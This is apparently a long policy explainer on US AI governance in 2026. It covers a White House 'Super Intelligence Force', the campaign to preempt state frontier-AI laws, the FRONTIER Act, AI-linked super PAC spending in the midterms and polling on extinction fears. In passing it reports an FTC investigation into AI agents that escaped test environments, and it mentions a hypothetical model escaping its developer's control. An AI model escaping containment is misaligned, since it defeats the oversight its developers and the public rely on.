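On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, the closest thing to either. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. All six are government officials. Clayton seems to be the promised overseer, and *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) gives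 him the title "AI czar," which Sacks used to hold.

The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no budget or legal powers, but its members have considerable powers of their own, and two of them were already in disputes with companies they now oversee. Ferguson had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, over agents that escaped from test environments. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of its dispute with Anthropic. Such officials could put real pressure on a company that ignored the accord. But a company has a strong reason not to volunteer bad news to an overseer who is investigating it, and METR, also under investigation, is the sort of organization that companies would ask to do the audits.

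The idea of an industry self-regulatory organization, which stalled in August, also returned. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's job is to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may allow the industry to set up such an organization for safety and security standards. Common standards would stop each company from judging itself against its own intentions, but without a law, the organization still could not make Microsoft or Amazon join.

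The force had begun work by mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This instruction fills a gap in the accord, which includes no reporting to the government. It also partly revives the idea behind the reporting duty that Trump ended in January 2025, though companies now have no legal obligation to comply.

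The audits are harder to track. The accord sets no start date for them, so a company that hasn't commissioned one isn't late. Companies also don't have to announce audits they have finished. On October 10 the Associated Press reported that the administration had not yet given details of how the accord would prevent what Altman called "bad things." If the force's 120 days began when it started work, they run out in mid-February 2027.

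## The campaign to override state AI laws

The Super Intelligence Force can tell AI companies to report safety incidents but, unlike California, cannot fine them if they don't. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so state laws are the main binding rules on catastrophic AI risk in the United States. Much of the industry wants the federal government to preempt these laws. Attempts to pass preemption through Congress failed twice in 2025, and Trump then tried to achieve part of it by executive order. As of early December 2026, Congress still had not passed a preemption law.

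### The state laws on catastrophic risk

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who report dangers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

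New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, notes that RAISE has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours but no whistleblower protections. Illinois legislators passed a third such law in 2026.

California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below extinction. Like Biden's reporting rule, the law mostly requires disclosure and gives officials no power to stop a release.

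States have also passed many AI laws on other subjects, such as discrimination, fake sexual images and chatbots for children. Preemption proposals differ mainly in how many of these laws they would override along with the safety laws.

### Who asked for what

A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the simplest way to obey 50 different laws is to follow the strictest one. California's legislature can therefore set terms for the whole country, and a company that dislikes such laws has to fight them state by state. A federal statute overriding state AI laws would end that, and it would outlast Trump's presidency.

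Lobbying reports do not record which side a client took, so public statements are more useful for working out what each company wanted. In its March 2025 comments on the planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI complained about the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures and proposed that companies get relief from them in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned for preemption, and super PACs with industry money later backed candidates who supported it.

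Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, calling it too blunt. That September, the company endorsed SB 53 but said it would prefer a federal standard. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it and called for a federal law.

Nearly all the big developers want one national rule, but they disagree about how much regulation to accept in exchange. OpenAI's position seems to have moved toward Anthropic's after the state laws passed.

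### Two failures in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. One section would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models or automated decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, examined a sample of existing state laws and found five areas at risk: consumer protection, government use of AI, children's online safety, transparency requirements and harms from AI-generated content. The House text had no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

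Senate rules let a budget bill pass with a simple majority but exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants, so that a state wanting the money would have to refrain from regulating AI. A compromise that shortened the ban to five years fell apart, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the collapse to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans.

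The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clearly going to lose.

House Republican leaders tried again that fall, looking for a way to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly urged them on, but they gave up in early December. He signed his own executive order on December 11.

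### The December 2025 order

The order (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*) argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and that some states force "ideological bias" into models. These are its working parts, as the Federal Register prints them:

| Section | Instruction | Deadline | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days | Judges decide the cases |
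| 4 | The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Being on the list does not make a law invalid |
| 5(a) | Commerce denies listed states some leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Only as far as federal law allows |
| 5(b) | Agencies consider withholding other grants from states that pass or enforce such laws | None | Congress sets the terms of many grants |
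| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones | 90 days after Commerce's list | The FCC needs authority from Congress |
| 7 | The FTC explains when its ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers | March 11, 2026 | A policy statement is not a binding rule |
| 8 | Two White House advisers draft a preemption bill | None | Congress has to pass it |

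The broadband money comes from a $42 billion program to connect rural and poor areas. A listed state risks losing only the funds it would not need for building networks, so it could still build them.

Under Section 8, the draft bill may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions limit only the draft bill, so the task force can still sue over a child safety law if the attorney general thinks it unlawful.

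The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Section 4 is the bigger threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because it tells the Commerce Department to list state laws that may force developers to "disclose or report information" in ways that violate the Constitution. Section 6 tells the FCC to consider a federal reporting standard, even though Trump had ended Biden's reporting duty 11 months earlier, apparently because a federal standard could displace the states' versions.

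None of this changed any state's law. SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after the order, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week after it. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, though it can make legislators worry about lawsuits and lost grants.

Past rulings aren't encouraging for the administration. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a Vermont patient sue a drugmaker over a warning label that federal regulators had approved, and it refused to defer to the regulators' statement that their approval overrode state law. (The drugmaker lost, although the CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive* lists the case as a victory for preemption.) Courts could likewise refuse to defer to an FTC policy statement. In 2023 the Supreme Court also upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected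 were in other states. That makes it harder to argue that a state AI law is invalid just because it has effects beyond the state's borders.

### The lawsuits

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on January 9, 2026, according to *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* by the law firm BakerHostetler. In two prominent cases that year, the Justice Department backed lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI had already filed.

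The first was against Colorado. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon as saying the state was forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". In court the department made a narrower argument. Colorado's law exempts AI systems that people use "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department argued that this exemption permits unequal treatment by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires.

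xAI then got much of what it wanted without a ruling. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had decided whether to block it temporarily. In return, xAI agreed to wait for the state's detailed rules before asking for that decision. Other companies got no such promise.

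Minnesota did not make a deal. Its law bans technology that makes realistic fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, claiming it violated free speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that he relied mainly on xAI's delay of almost three months after the law passed and on the lack of irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the free speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI appealed the same day.

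Musk has given more to Trump's side than anyone else in the technology industry, so it looks bad that the department keeps joining his company's cases. But the December order singled out Colorado's law four months before the department joined the company's case over it.

Neither case is about catastrophic risk, so neither is much help in predicting how SB 53 would fare in court. SB 53 does not dictate a model's answers, which rules out the complaint about ideological bias. A company might do better by arguing that the law forces it to speak. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2024, when it blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated content.

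### The bills of 2026

In its legislative framework, published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. States would lose power over the development of models for three years but could still regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers would have federal duties that closely resembled the state ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft largely shared the state laws' definitions, including the 10²⁶ threshold.

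Accounts differed on whether the draft would preempt the state safety laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not affect them. But Trahan's office said the laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to a Roll Call story that ArcaMax republished, and the draft did not distinguish that from preemption. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, also said the draft could preempt all three.

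After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan's office published, bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risk
- outside audits and verification
- reports to government of safety incidents

States could still protect minors, regulate people and businesses that use AI, decide what their own agencies buy, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal disclosure rules, for up to $1 million per violation per day. If the Justice Department sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

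The change won over at least one critic, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge. It had opposed the June draft because that version would have stopped states from passing even light transparency rules. It endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press statements. But the sponsors had also dropped the three-year limit, so the narrower preemption would be permanent.

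In other respects the bill is much tougher than SB 53. The biggest developers would have to hire a federally licensed outside assessor, who would report to the government at least every six months. The government could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Disobeying a suspension could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of such a risk in any other way. This would partly protect companies from improvised orders, but probably not from one like the Commerce Department's June order shutting down two Anthropic models. The department based that order on the risk from foreign military intelligence.

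*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. They discussed making developers design their products to prevent catastrophes, letting the government block unsafe models, and overriding state laws. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the November election.

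The FRONTIER Act was still with House committees in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next one. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control but thinks the change could make a federal standard possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

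### The case for one national rule

Catastrophic risk is a more natural subject for federal law than most of what states regulate, because a model that escapes its developer's control in San Francisco can do damage in Ohio within seconds, and people in Ohio have no vote in California. Unlike a state safety office, federal agencies have classified intelligence about foreign hackers and can negotiate with China. If Congress gave the federal government the power to suspend a dangerous model, Americans would have a protection that SB 53 does not give Californians.

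The usual argument about compliance costs has some force against laws like Colorado's, which can reach thousands of ordinary businesses. It is weaker against the frontier safety laws, which apply to a handful of very rich companies and require much the same things. A developer can write one safety plan for every state and report every incident within 72 hours. The argument would be stronger if 20 more states passed laws with their own definitions. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, makes that version of it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, where he contrasts uniform safety standards with "a fifty-state patchwork".

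Supporters of preemption also cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access while the industry was young. The Center for American Progress (2025) points out that this law was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. The 1998 ban was also meant to last three years, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016, so opponents have reason to doubt that a temporary AI moratorium would stay temporary.

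### The case against removing state rules first

If Congress had passed the 2025 moratorium, no American law would have required a frontier developer to publish a safety plan or report an escaped model. The main substitute would be the companies' promises in the September accord, most of which nobody can enforce.

States also do useful work before Congress is ready to legislate. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the June draft's duties to disclose risks and report incidents resembled those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the federal drafters were borrowing from laws they planned to override. The state laws also give companies a reason to accept federal audits in exchange for overriding them. If Congress overrode them first, the industry would have much less to gain from agreeing to audits.

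Americans for Responsible Innovation raised a more practical objection to the FRONTIER Act: preemption would start at once, while federal oversight would take years to build. The bill's text supports this. If it became law on March 1, 2027, and a model escaped its developer's control on March 10, California could no longer enforce its 15-day deadline for reporting the incident. The federal deadline is 72 hours, but officials would have until August 28 to set up the confidential system through which companies would report. The biggest developers would not need a licensed assessor until at least a year after the government had licensed the first one.

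The bill would probably override California's SB 53. California might argue that its law remains in force because the bill bars only "new" obligations and SB 53 is older, but the bill also stops states from enforcing such laws, and its sponsors say they want a single standard. Section 9 has no clause to prevent the gap between state and federal duties, which Congress could avoid by letting each state duty expire only when the matching federal one begins.

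A harder disagreement is over whether states should be allowed to go further than Congress. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Center for American Progress prefers the Clean Air Act's approach, in which federal standards are a minimum and states may adopt stronger ones. That would protect people if the federal rules turned out too weak, but it would not give companies the single rule they want.

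A federal ceiling on state AI rules is easier to defend if Congress is likely to raise it as models become more dangerous, but Congress's record so far is poor. State officials have kept acting in the meantime. On November 15, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the cybersecurity incidents involving its models. He alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would still allow such a suit under general consumer protection law, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have given OpenAI an argument for dismissal.

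## Election spending by AI companies and their opponents

Only Congress can override state AI laws by statute, and in 2026 both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on congressional elections. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs on federal candidates at $72.3 million by November 6. Groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million of that, and industry-aligned groups spent $27.9 million, although the industry side had raised more.

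White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, gives a higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, probably because she counts a different set of groups. Neither figure covers state elections or the post-election reports due on December 3.

### The rival groups and their donors

| Group | Main known donors | Money raised or promised | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
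| Leading the Future and affiliates | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | More than $140 million announced by April 2026 | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws |
| Meta's committees | Meta | About $65 million planned | State politicians friendly to AI |
| Public First Action and affiliates | Anthropic, $40 million; Dario Amodei, $1 million | More than $80 million by June 30, 2026 | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without them |
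| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees and teachers' unions | $11.7 million by October 2026 | To make AI industry money "politically toxic" |

Leading the Future started in August 2025. It supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, pays for issue advertising that promotes federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The network's supporters argue that regulation entrenches big companies and helps China. In October 2026, the network said that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should be building a broad coalition. By then it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

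The network announced its $140 million total in the spring (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), five times what the industry side spent on federal candidates. Some of the money may never have arrived. The Brockmans had promised $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), but Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff around the end of September that he had no plans to give the second half. He called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal messages to trace the decision to pressure from OpenAI's employees. Issue advertising also explains part of the gap, since it does not count as spending on candidates. The network finished the election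 with just over $20 million in the bank.

Meta mostly works through its own committees in state politics. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project and a California committee whose initials spell "META". The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races, starting in Texas and Illinois. Spending on state races makes sense for a company that opposes state AI laws, because state legislative seats cost far less to contest than seats in Congress. It also keeps most of Meta's money out of the federal totals. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that safety groups have spent on state races too.

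A smaller industry-aligned group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republicans for the Senate. It spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa, all of whom lost.

On the other side, Public First Action is a nonprofit with three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans). Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that a quarter of the $80 million came in during the last ten days of June, which the organizers attributed to a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks.

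Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that both gifts were made on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The condition matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's issue advertising, the nonprofit can send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs. Amodei's own gift went directly to a super PAC, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

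Several other groups on the same side had different funders. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded You Can Push Back. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded Dream NYC. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly attacked candidates instead of supporting them. Gage classes these two as populists, who worry less about the technology itself than about who controls it. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, put the side's total spending at $48 million by mid-October, including gifts from individuals.

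### The method borrowed from Fairshake

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also Fairshake's spokesman. The Intercept (2024) reported that the crypto industry raised over $197 million for the 2024 elections and that at least $133 million went into federal races.

Fairshake spent much of its money in a few states. Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state* lists more than $40 million in Ohio, where the Republican Bernie Moreno unseated Senator Sherrod Brown, and about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. The advertisements against Porter didn't mention cryptocurrency. Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat almost at once, saying that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate".

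A burst of advertising can make more difference in a primary than in the November election, because few people vote in primaries and they cannot choose by party when all the candidates belong to the same one. In a safe district, the primary also decides who goes to Congress.

Leaving the industry out of the advertisements also makes sense. Most people don't want to elect a champion of AI or crypto, as the reporter Matt Sledge explained in a discussion published by The Intercept (2026), but they may respond to an advertisement about something else, and the winner will remember who paid for it. In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, the two industries' advertisements featured promises to fight Trump and support liberal policies, with only occasional allusions to AI or crypto, according to Fortune (2026). Trump supporters in the industry helped pay for some of these advertisements.

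The most valuable effect of attacking one politician is the warning to the others. Spending $10 million against each of the 435 members of the House would cost $4.35 billion. A group with $100 million can afford only ten such attacks, but many more members have a reason to be careful because nobody knows who the ten will be. The group may not need to spend the money if members believe that it will.

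The threat depends on a record of winning, and the Illinois results hurt that record. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate. The Standard-Examiner reported that it also spent nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state legislator who had supported laws regulating both industries, and that he won too. Think Big backed former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his race for another Illinois seat.

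Fairshake's biggest failure came in November, when Brown won his race to return to the Senate despite the $64 million crypto groups spent to stop him. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million had backed losing candidates.

### Alex Bores in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first target. He was running for an open House seat in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the June 23, 2026 primary would effectively decide the winner.

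Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, 29% of everything the industry side spent on federal candidates that year. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that sells to ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The charge was damaging among Manhattan Democrats but unrelated to the RAISE Act. It was also an odd charge for the group to make, because a Palantir leader was among its donors. Bores said he had left Palantir over its work for ICE.

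The attack drew in money for Bores. Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge gives a lower figure of $21.3 million for both networks together, which would leave about $13 million for Bores. The figure in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) is higher, perhaps because it includes allied groups such as Dream NYC. By any of these counts, Bores's supporters heavily outspent Leading the Future. The race accounted for about 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries nationwide.

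Bores came second to Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. Leading the Future had beaten its main target but didn't get a friendlier congressman, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and rejected both sides' involvement in the race.

The effect of the spending is unclear. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) argued the day before the vote that the attacks had raised Bores's support and that the crypto method does not work for AI. His defeat doesn't refute her argument, since he may have started well behind a candidate with strong local connections, but it makes "spectacular failure" too strong. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

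Other legislators could conclude from his campaign that if they write an AI safety law, opponents may spend $8 million attacking them, but other donors may spend much more defending them. Opponents of the crypto industry could not count on such a defense in 2024.

### Races in November

After New York, Leading the Future, the industry's main network, became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

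The big exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican Darline Graham. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) found that pro-AI groups had spent more than three times as much for her as for any other candidate. Estimates of the final sum range from $3.2 million (Gage, from federal filings) to $4.8 million (Stan). The industry's advertisements left out AI, but Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, raised the subject, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won the race.

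A group can count a primary as a win even if its candidate later loses the general election, as happened with Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st district. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help her in the Republican primary, which she won. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost to the Democrat Don Davis in November (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

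In the Democratic primary for Colorado's 8th district, You Can Push Back spent $977,000 on Manny Rutinel. Public First's network spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Rutinel won both the primary and the general election.

In Florida's 25th district, the industry network Leading the Future backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by the rival network Public First. Leading the Future's other general-election victories came in safe seats.

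Public First had its own success in California, where it supported Scott Wiener, who wrote the state's AI safety law, SB 53, for a San Francisco seat. Wiener will sit in the next Congress, unlike the co-author of New York's AI safety law.

### Win rates

Shortly after the New York primary, Leading the Future could claim success in 26 of its 27 completed primaries, including the defeat of Bores. Public First could claim success in 10 of 11, losing only Bores's race. The table compares these records with the general-election races that Gage names for each network. Those races do not include Leading the Future's safe seats.

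| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | 26 of 27 (96%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Named general-election races | 1 of 4 (25%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Democrats among those | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Republicans among those | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

A candidate's party predicts these November results much better than the network does. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, in a year when Democrats took control of Congress. Public First seems to have beaten Leading the Future mainly because it backed more Democrats in the closely watched races.

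The primary figures have a different problem. Groups often back candidates who would win anyway. Suppose a super PAC spends $150,000 on each of 19 incumbents in safe seats and $10 million on one candidate who loses a close race. It can advertise a 95% win rate, although 78% of its money went to the loser and the rest probably changed nothing.

Real groups come close to this. White's election-night guide sorted 171 contests in which crypto and AI super PACs had spent money. Safe bets made up 61% of the contests but received only 18% of the money. A Fairshake spokesman boasted that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

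Spending on candidates who are certain to win can still buy goodwill. A member who would have won anyway may feel grateful, or at least return a phone call. But a win rate doesn't measure how much goodwill or how many votes the spending gained.

The populist groups' perfect record has the same weakness. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten candidates in total. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans running in a good year for Democrats. That can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, who is a Democrat. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, even though they publish for the Center for AI Safety, which would benefit from claiming a larger effect.

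A better test would measure how many votes the advertisements moved, using polls from before and after they ran or comparisons with similar districts where nobody spent. Bores's case is poorly suited to this because he was attacked and supported at the same time. In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future disagrees, saying that "2028 will show who actually cares" and that it is committed for several elections.

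### The objection that safety money is industry money

In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants tighter limits on political money, groups Anthropic with OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz as "Big AI". It says that together they have given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups, and that this drowns out ordinary voters.

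Anthropic has commercial reasons to spend beyond the edge that costly audits would give it over start-ups. It competes with OpenAI for customers and presents itself as the more careful company. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, quotes Molly White as saying the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

When Anthropic made its first gift, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while other people's "vast resources" went to opponents of regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and has given to candidates in both parties, made a similar argument to Curi. He had seen crypto money shape candidates' positions in 2024, and he worried that politicians would be afraid to speak if a rich and ruthless group might target them. On this view, spending by AI safety supporters lets candidates say what they think because they know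 someone will defend them.

A legislator who relies on Public First's money for this kind of insurance also has a reason not to upset Public First, whatever she thinks of a particular bill. The reply is most convincing for spending that responds to an attack, as in Manhattan. It is weaker for races such as Alabama's 2nd district, where the network put $960,000 into a Republican primary.

The fight over candidates also involves more than the interests of two companies. OpenAI employees gave money to the safety side and pressed their company's president to stop funding the other side. Teachers' unions are involved too, and they have no shares in Anthropic to protect. Anthropic is a very important donor to Public First Action, but not the only one that matters. Its $40 million is about two-fifths of the money the group is known to have raised, assuming that the July gift came on top of the $80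 million announced in June.

Anthropic is paying to promote rules that would bind it, while Leading the Future's donors are paying for lighter rules on companies they own or invest in. Both are corporate influence, and a voter who objects to unlimited corporate money should object to both. But a company asking to be regulated has a less obvious reason to mislead the public than one asking for lighter rules.

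The safety side is hardest to defend on disclosure. Leading the Future's super PACs name their big donors, but Public First's super PACs get much of their money through a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calls for more openness from the safety groups and criticizes Dream NYC's close ties to Bores's campaign. Anthropic announced its own gifts, so the secrecy mainly protects the other donors.

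Leading the Future has been less open about where its money goes. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses Think Big and American Mission of hiding their real suppliers behind shell companies. Each super PAC had sent more than 90% of its spending to two corporations that were registered in Delaware on the same day and listed mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Campaign Legal Center filed the complaint with the FEC on May 5, 2026, but the commission lacked a quorum to act on it before the election.

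## Voters, Republican critics and the 2026 midterm elections

Most of the industry's political spending goes against public opinion. In 2026, majorities in both parties wanted stricter rules for AI than Trump did, and few people trusted the executives building it. But voters ranked AI well below the cost of living as an issue, and they were more angry about local data centers than worried about extinction.

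### How many people fear extinction

The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) between September 24 and 27, after the wave of warnings from AI company staff and just before the White House lunch. Of those interviewed, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The combined 73% includes people who think extinction is unlikely but worth some worry. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it.

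The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, and 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Those voters are far more pessimistic than most experts. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5%.

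Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll listed AI as one of their top two issues, and only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. Someone who really expected everyone to die would presumably rank AI first, so many of the 27% may have agreed with an alarming statement without thinking much about it. Jain believes the danger stays theoretical for people until they see the effects in their own lives.

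Trust in the leaders of AI companies is very low. Quinnipiac found that 45% of adults had no trust in them at all, another 29% answered "not so much", and only 3% had a lot.

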